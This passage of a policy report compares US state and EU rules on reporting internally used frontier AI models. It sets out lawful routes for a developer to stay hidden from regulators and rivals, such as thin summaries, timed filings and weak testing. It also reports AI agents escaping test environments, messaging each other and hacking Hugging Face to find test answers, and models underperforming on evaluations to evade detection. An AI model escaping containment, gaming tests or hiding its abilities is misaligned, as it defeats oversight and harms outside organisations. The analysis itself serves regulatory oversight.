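New York's regulator could also make more information public without a new law. Its annual report may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it does not compromise trade secrets or security. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. The office could conceivably publish a count of companies using models above some capability level, or require a notice when such use begins, though the act does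 not require it to do either.

In New York and Illinois, large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years in New York or every year in Illinois. The statements cover names, offices, owners and contact details, but not models. Each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, which competitors can use to help judge whether a rival has the same duties.

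Of the three states, Illinois makes the most information available to competitors. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of SB 315 that covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. A competitor might learn from these that the developer had failed to file its summaries, or had used a model extensively without the review its framework called for. This would tell the competitor about the developer's conduct rather than its models' capabilities, and could come a year or more after the event.

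The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good reason to ask companies for evidence instead of prescribing technical safeguards, but it doesn't settle who should see the evidence. For unreleased models, all three states have mostly not shared the evidence they receive.

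### Implementation so far

California has set up a confidential online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Its public reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal but does not list filings or the companies that made them, so a developer cannot use it to check whether a rival is meeting its deadlines.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California still has many choices to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. They also want the state to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They mainly hope that SB 53 will produce evidence for future policy. Confidential reports can serve that purpose without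 informing competitors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. In February, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have clarified them before releasing the model. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

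According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project also accused OpenAI in September of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of loss of control. Outsiders could make this accusation because they could compare a public promise with what OpenAI had published. They can't make that comparison for an internal-use summary, because they don't know what the company filed or whether it filed at all.

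California's incident reporting rules did not cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the breach did not involve. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

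The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

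Public nuisance is a much older and broader legal concept than SB 53's reporting duties. The case could still reveal facts about an unreleased model, since court filings are usually public unless a judge seals them. But litigation is a slow and unpredictable way for competitors to learn about each other, and it begins only after something has visibly gone wrong.

Federal opposition makes the future of all three laws uncertain. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating it while Congress had stalled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the New York amendments warns that they and SB 53 could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation, including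 an executive order. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law while the AI company xAI sought an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one. The original law regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so what happened to it is only weak evidence of how safety reporting laws would fare.

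A new federal law could replace state reporting or extend it to the whole country. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an appetite for regulation in the new Congress but notes that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. In late September, leading AI executives endorsed the president's preference for self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting requirement in place of its own. It has no provision for sharing internal-use summaries with competitors, and a federal law modelled on it would presumably keep them confidential too.

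### What a competitor learns

The state can learn within three months how a developer assesses the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, and can learn of a serious incident within days or weeks. Competitors learn how the developer says it manages such risks, and what it found when assessing a model it has chosen to release. While a model is still internal, they learn almost nothing about it from the mandatory reports.

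Confidential filings therefore do not shorten the observation delay. The state also cannot easily replace the missing threat from rivals, because none of the three laws lets officials order a pause when a summary shows that a model is dangerous. Officials can penalize a developer for failing to report, misleading the public or breaking its own framework, but a developer that files honestly may keep racing.

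Developers could use SB 53 for mutual restraint because it makes their published frameworks binding. A developer could promise in its framework to announce, within a week, that it had begun using a model above a stated capability level. Breaking that promise would violate state law. If the developer dropped the promise instead, it would have to publish the change within 30 days, which is less time than it took competitors to learn of Mythos Preview.

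A rival could make the same promise without any agreement between the two developers. From 2028, the Illinois audits would give each some assurance that the other was keeping its promise. The maximum penalty is small compared with the value of a large lead, so the promise would be worth most if a breach also led the rival to resume racing.

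## What the EU AI Act requires before a model is released

Under the EU AI Act, a developer may have to tell the European Commission about a model before finishing its training. None of the three state laws gives officials notice that early. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that its developer never releases. And most reports under the Act go only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

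The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a well-funded company with few customers has the same duties as a large one once the Act covers its model.

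### Does the Act cover internal use?

The Act is a product law, so its duties generally begin when a product reaches the EU market or someone in the EU starts using it. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to do a job. Article 2(1) covers companies that place a model or a system on the EU market or put a system into service there. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act has no equivalent rule for a model by itself, although the duties that matter most for monitoring apply to models.

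Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, explains how the Act could cover models used only inside the company that developed them. A model needs tools and access to do useful work there, so it normally becomes part of a system. If staff in an EU office start using that system, the company has arguably put it into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer puts it into service as part of its own system. The duties for models would then apply from the start of internal use. Pistillo adds that if internal general-purpose models were excluded, the Act could oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

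The opposite reading relies on Article 2(1), which mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97 itself exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

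Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether using a model to write code for the next training run qualifies. The next model will be a product, but the developer could keep selling its current products without that code. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

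Article 2(8), one of the AI Act's two exclusions for research, exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. In Pistillo's view, this exclusion ends when internal use begins. On that reading, scoring a model on a coding benchmark would be outside the Act, but using it to write the company's code would not.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might argue that this covers a model that does AI research. Pistillo thinks the exclusion is narrow, because Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research. The EU's chemicals regulation draws a similar line, treating controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance per year as scientific and scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, a model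 trained to study how deception arises could be exempt, while one that makes training runs more efficient would not.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific, and a company may use basic research on how models learn in its next product. But a general-purpose model that also helps with commercial work would fail the sole-purpose requirement, wherever the line between scientific and commercial research lies.

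These disputes matter less for a model that the company later releases. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities, and expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risk from then on. It also treats everything the company later builds on that run as the same model, so the Act would probably cover a stronger internal version of a released model. Coverage is least clear for a model from a new pre-training run that the company does not release.

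### Notice before training ends

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk criterion or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of training operations before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two weeks begin when the developer makes it.

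The developer in the California example began using its model internally on April 1, 2027, and released it on October 1. If it started pre-training on January 1 and made its estimate that day, the Commission would hear of the model by January 15, eleven weeks before internal use began and more than eight months before release. California would receive its first summary on June 30.

The notification could therefore reveal part of a hidden lead that the state laws miss entirely, but only to the Commission. It also contains little information. The developer estimates training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and explains how it made the estimate. It has to describe the model's capabilities only if it argues that the model poses no systemic risk. A competitor that saw the compute figure could still learn something from it. If a company's largest run so far used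 2 × 10²⁶ operations and it notified the Commission of a run using 2 × 10²⁷, it would probably not appear to be holding back. A run no larger than earlier ones would be weaker evidence that the company was holding back, because it can also make progress through better algorithms without using more compute.

A developer that plans to keep a model internal might argue that it does not have to notify the Commission. The Act defines a model's provider partly as the company that places it on the market, and Article 52 does not address a company that plans no release. When training starts, a company may not have decided whether to release the model. If a company fails to give a required notification, the Commission can classify the model without one and fine the company, but the Commission first has to find out that the model exists.

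Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list could be a good public signal, and an entry would reveal that a model exists without revealing how capable it is.

However, Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model to the list, and the Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer could plausibly claim that an unannounced training run is a trade secret. Most models will therefore probably appear on the list only after their developers have announced them, when the listing no longer helps competitors.

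### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In its instructions for submitting documents, the European Commission says it expects companies that have not signed to report to the AI Office on how they intend to comply with the Act.

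Signatories of the Code give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage systemic risk. They also commit to assessing risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and to continuing development, release or use only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. The Code defines use to include a signatory's own use, so this commitment can cover models used only internally. The commitment comes close to a promise to pace development, although the company makes the initial judgment about what risk is acceptable.

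The Model Report is the detailed safety document on a particular model. Signatories must submit it to the AI Office when they place the model on the market, and update it after material changes. According to the passages Pistillo quotes, it describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It also covers differences in risk and safeguards between the versions the company sells or uses, and outlines how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months.

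A competitor would learn far more about a developer's pace from this than from California's internal-use summaries. The six-month account includes any use of other AI models in development. A report on a released model could therefore suggest that the company was using an unreleased one to improve it, though a high-level description might not identify that model.

When a Model Report is due depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which is disputed. If only release counts, a model that stays inside the company never needs a report. If internal use also counts, the report is due when that use begins in the EU. Under that reading, if staff in the EU had used Mythos Preview from the first day, Anthropic would have had to send the AI Office a report by February 24, six weeks before the public announcement.

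| Channel | When it is due | Who sees it | Does it cover a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after the developer knows that the model will meet the criterion | Commission | Disputed |
| Public list | No deadline | Everyone | Disputed, and trade secrecy may keep the model off it |
| Framework | Covers the company's general procedures | AI Office, sometimes the public in summary | Its procedures may, but it need not name the model |
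| Model Report | When the model goes on the market | AI Office, sometimes the public in summary | Only if internal use counts as market placement |
| Serious incident report | After a serious incident | AI Office | Disputed |

On the narrow reading, the AI Office might receive no specific information about a purely internal model unless it requests it. On the broad reading, it would learn of the model during training and receive a full report once internal use began. The public would not necessarily see any of this information, because under the Code, signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

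The Commission appears to read the Act fairly broadly. It told Soares that the duties run from the start of pre-training until a model is retired. Soares also writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a testing environment. If the Act did require that report, its incident rules cover at least some events during testing.

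### Enforcement and the first inquiries

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, evaluate them independently and require companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, which for any company above California's revenue threshold is at least fifteen times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

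These powers go further than those of the three states, but a company cannot withdraw a model from the market if it never put it there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out to Soares that a company can claim to have shut down one model and switched to another.

The Commission had sent its first formal requests for information by September. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

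In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

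The research exemption gives the companies a serious legal defence, because both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

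An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, although the article's drafters presumably had deliberate trials in mind. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a broader theory that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

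The choice between these theories affects how early regulators could monitor an internal model. If the Act applies only after an escape has affected the EU market, the Commission gains authority over the model too late to warn competitors of a hidden lead. If the companies are instead found to have failed to assess risk during internal research, developers would have a reason to document their models from the start of training, and the AI Office would have grounds to ask for those documents.

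Competitors would still need the Commission to share some of what it learned. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to pace the technology, which may give the Commission an opportunity to do so. It could tell them, for instance, that none of them had notified it of a training run above a given size, without revealing any one company's plans.

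## How a developer could comply and still stay hidden

The European Commission and the states can pass on only what they know, and they learn most of it from the developers. A developer could obey all of these laws and still reveal very little about an unreleased model that puts it ahead.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a bill in the US Congress called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in all of them.

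One way a developer could comply and still stay hidden is through unclear scope in the reporting rules. A company may label a model as research while relying on it as a tool to speed up work on the model's successor, and the rules often don't specify whether such a model counts as research or as a tool in use.

Periodic reports can also miss changes to an internal model. Companies update released models in distinct versions because customers need them to stay stable. An internal model has no such customers, so between two reports its developer can retrain it on the company's code, connect it to new tools or split it into several specialised variants.

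Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign that a purely internal model exists. New York's register will list developers but not their models, and California has no register.

These gaps leave developers several ways to stay hidden. The table groups them by what they affect: whether a duty applies (scope), when a report arrives (timing), what it contains (content), or how well the company tested the model (measurement). The last column assumes that a regulator shares its findings with rivals, which no law yet requires.

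| Weak point | Route | Lawful? | Effect on what rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Keep a model below the compute threshold | Yes | Racing does not show up |
| Scope | Move the work to another company | Yes, but it fails if one controls the other | Racing does not show up |
| Scope | Describe the use as limited, or as research | Unsettled | Racing is less likely to show up |
| Scope | Keep the model out of a jurisdiction | Yes | Racing does not show up there |
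| Timing | Start just after a filing, or file less often | Yes, if the schedule is reasonable | Longer observation delay |
| Timing | Postpone the assessment | Yes, if the developer's framework allows it | Longer observation delay |
| Content | File a thin summary, or redact | Yes, unless misleading or unjustified | Racing is less likely to show up |
| Content | Make many small changes | Probably | Both |
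| Measurement | Test without drawing out full ability | Yes, if in good faith | Racing is less likely to show up |

No public evidence shows that a developer has used any of these routes to hide that it was racing. That is only weakly reassuring, because California's filings are confidential and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

### Staying outside the law's scope

SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages. If it pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. But the threshold does not count the computing power a trained model uses when it runs, and increasing that can also make the model more capable.

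The threshold also applies to each model separately. If a large frontier developer trained a more efficient model using fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it could leave that model out of its internal-use summaries, even if it outperformed all the company's other models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that better algorithms could produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. It also noted that the threshold missed DeepSeek's latest models, although nothing suggests that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was trying to avoid a Californian law.

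Outsiders have trouble telling which models are above the threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment cited estimates that a few were, including models from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number at zero. More models have probably crossed the threshold since, but a rival would still struggle to tell whether a particular internal model requires a report.

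A developer can't escape SB 53's fullest duties by moving a model to a subsidiary, because the law combines the revenue of all companies under common control. A separate company could avoid those duties if nobody with large revenue controls it. A growing company could also avoid them temporarily, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If its annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

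The least certain boundary is in SB 53's rule on reviewing risk assessments before a developer decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively", which could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its output. The word does not appear in the duty to file internal-use summaries, but a developer that considers its use limited might skip the review, and without an assessment it would have nothing to summarise.

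OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, shows how much discretion the wording leaves. OpenAI applies its risk processes to models it deploys externally and "in some cases internally", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but it does not specify the cases. SB 53 requires a framework to cover risks from internal use and lists circumvention as one example, so OpenAI's wording seems narrower than the law's, although the framework provides for approving models for internal use.

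OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also treats release as the main checkpoint. A model at its "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. The company requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the higher "Critical" level. Both documents describe OpenAI's commitments and are not evidence that it has left a model unassessed.

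Labeling a model as research matters most in the EU, where the exemptions are in dispute. Location also matters most there. A company could keep an internal model away from its European staff and argue that it never put the model into service in the EU. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no such limit, so moving staff or servers would not obviously get around that law.

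AI companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, according to the summary of *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026). That makes it plausible that a developer would keep an internal model out of offices where it would have to be reported. This would be harder to detect than a missing release, which customers can see, because nobody outside the company can see which offices have access to an internal model.

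### Choosing when to report

A developer that starts using a model on a random day will wait about 45 days on average for its next quarterly filing. If it starts the day after a filing, it will wait about 90. SB 53 doesn't forbid this timing, and the developer can lengthen the wait by giving the state another "reasonable" schedule. With filings every six months, the wait could be about 180 days.

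A developer can delay disclosure further by postponing the assessment. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no deadline for carrying one out. The developer in the earlier California example began using its model internally on April 1, 2027. If it assessed the model on July 5, the June filing would contain nothing about the model. The state would receive the first summary on September 30, 182 days after internal use began and one day before the model's release.

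This is lawful only if the developer's framework lets it use the model before assessing it. That order is easier to defend if the use is not "extensive". The word describes the scope of use, but because it is undefined, a developer could also rely on it to delay the assessment.

OpenAI's framework allows a milder postponement of its reports under the EU Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This matters little if the release happens on time, but OpenAI does not explain what it would do if the release were delayed.

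### One model from January to March

Internal-use summaries need not include test results or describe methods. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators therefore have to accept a company's description of its models without a technical way to check it.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, while connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the model may be much more capable, yet the company may have treated every change as immaterial under its own criteria.

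Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model weekly and reassesses it if an update raises its score on a test of AI research ability by at least 5 points. Each update raises the score by 1.5 points.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Assessment | 40 | – | – |
| February 1 | Fourth update | 46 | 1.5 | 6 |
| March 1 | Eighth update | 52 | 1.5 | 12 |
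| March 29 | Twelfth update | 58 | 1.5 | 18 |

No single update is large enough to require a reassessment, so the company does not do one. On March 31 it sends the state a summary of an 86-day-old assessment, made when the model scored 40. If the company next assesses the model in April, the state learns of that assessment on June 30, 170 days after the first update. If the company then reports only that the risk remains acceptable, the state may never learn how fast the model improved. Updating the model in small steps therefore lengthens the delay and makes racing less likely to be detected.

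The company may not have meant to hide anything, since frequent small updates are a normal way to improve a model. The problem is comparing each version with the one before. If the company had compared each version with the last one it assessed, it would have had to reassess the model on February 1.

A better comparison would not by itself trigger a report in California. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, but this requirement applies to the transparency reports due at release. If a model stays inside the company, the state still has to wait for the next summary.

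The EU Code requires signatories to update a Model Report, without waiting for a fixed date, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code lists access to new tools as one possible reason, so the tools added in February might require an update. But the company makes that judgment, and the rule helps only if the model already has a Model Report.

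Redactions are less useful than short summaries for hiding information. They apply only to documents that a developer publishes, and the developer has to explain them and keep the original text for five years. A dishonest redaction would therefore leave evidence in the company's files, while a short summary might leave none.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A model's test score depends on how hard the testers try. Better prompts, more tools or more computing power can bring out abilities that a quick test misses. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that makes only a modest effort can therefore honestly report a score that understates its model's abilities. If it deliberately tested badly and then described the result as the model's full ability, it would probably break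 SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Proving that would be hard without records of the testers' instructions.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on this kind of measurement. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk but had not applied extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI argued that its policy required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

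OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI denied any violation. The case shows that a company's duties can depend on an ability it cannot measure well, though it doesn't show that OpenAI tested badly on purpose. Outsiders could at least argue about this model, because OpenAI had released it.

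Evaluations may also become less accurate as models improve. In OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control, a model in the lowest tier may subtly underperform on a test when instructed to, while one in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Reports on the most capable internal models, which matter most to rivals, could therefore be the least reliable.

OpenAI has sometimes erred on the side of caution, treating models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. This is sensible for safety, but it could cause false alarms among rivals who read the classification as a sign of racing. False alarms damage restraint even more than missed cases do.

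Even partial evasion makes restraint much harder to sustain. In the earlier repeated game, restraint required a δ of at least 0.71 when the report caught racing half the time and had a 5 percent rate of false alarms. If lawful evasion hid half of the cases the report would have caught, the required δ would rise to 0.87.

### What deters evasion

Fines cannot deter lawful ways of staying hidden, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation does little to deter unlawful ones. If a company expects a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 per violation.

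Under SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, the fine for a first offence could have been up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, or $50 million for a $500 million training run, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). But those fines were for causing harm or imminent danger, not for late or incomplete reports, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to revenue, or barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. They also note that any penalty depends on someone detecting the violation.

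Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement* describes the state attorney general's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Releasing a model can expose false reports the company made about it earlier. Customers and rivals can test the model, and investigators could compare it with what the company told the state while the model was internal. This risk gives a company that plans a release a reason not to lie in its summaries, but a company that never releases the model doesn't face it. The risk does much less to discourage racing, because rivals would have discovered the lead at release anyway, and by then the leader has had time to build it.

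The risk of leaks might be a stronger deterrent to hiding a model, particularly if many people use it. Suppose each employee who knows about the model has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that month is 39 percent if 500 employees know and 2 percent if 20 do. Extensive internal use is therefore hard to hide, unless the model does so much of the work itself that few people need to know about it.

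SB 53's new safeguards cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The provisions don't protect an engineer who tells a journalist that the company is racing lawfully. General Californian labour law protects other employees who report violations, but it doesn't cover reports of lawful racing.

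Late amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who discovers a problem is not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The protections are fairly strong for the people they cover. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But protected reports go to officials, so rivals hear of a hidden model only through an unprotected leak or a rumour, and rumours can also cause races.

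Reputation gives companies some reason to go beyond the law. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach although California's law did not require it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But the victim was an outside company, which made silence risky. A developer faces no such pressure over an internal model that works well and attracts no outside attention.

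### The case for confidentiality and narrow triggers

Developers have good reasons to resist some of the changes that would close these routes. An internal model may be more valuable than anything its developer sells, and Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate trade secrets in how they build and test models. A detailed file on such a model would attract thieves. In arguing against SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the internal-use summaries and said quarterly filings were unnecessary, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

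The groups also wanted clearer triggers. Researchers constantly try new things and may disagree about what counts as a risk, so a vague rule could punish an honest mistake. The groups objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They argued that a company may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. But they also thought the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, which would widen it to include the small but capable companies that SB 53's fullest duties miss.

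Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing in its letter to the committee that without a common rule, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It preferred disclosure to detailed technical requirements and favoured exempting smaller companies. Such an exemption limits the cost of regulation, but a small company could then comply without disclosing a very capable model.

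In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would spare companies duplicate work. But if the EU rules do not cover models that are never released, a company that had signed the Code could keep such a model without having to report on it to the EU or California.

Narrow reporting triggers can benefit developers and also support restraint among them. If companies had to report every weekly fine-tuning update, regulators might miss the important reports, and rivals who saw the reports might mistake routine work for racing. Requiring developers to reassess a model once its total improvement since the last assessment passes a set amount would catch the January-to-March model and exclude most routine changes.

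Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with monitoring between rivals. The trade groups' letter quoted a state working group's view that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security but need to take more care with specific vulnerabilities. A notice that only discloses that a model above a set capability level is in use would count as general detail, but a developer could still object on commercial grounds, because it would help competitors judge how far ahead the company was.

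## What happened in 2026 when companies disclosed incidents with unreleased models

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. At least two of the models were purely internal. California's reporting rules apparently did not require these disclosures, so the episode gives some idea of how rivals react when they learn of such incidents outside mandatory reporting.

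### How the incidents became public

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in these training runs left each other messages and reached the internet despite the company's restrictions. In July, during a cybersecurity test, agents running mainly on one of these models reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) noted that this model had already been released to the public.

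Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff made the connection on July 20, and the company disclosed its role the next day.

That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. A misconfiguration had left a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, connected to the internet. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

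Meta commented in early August, after The Information reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company. That report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on unnamed sources. Irregular had run this test too, and said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

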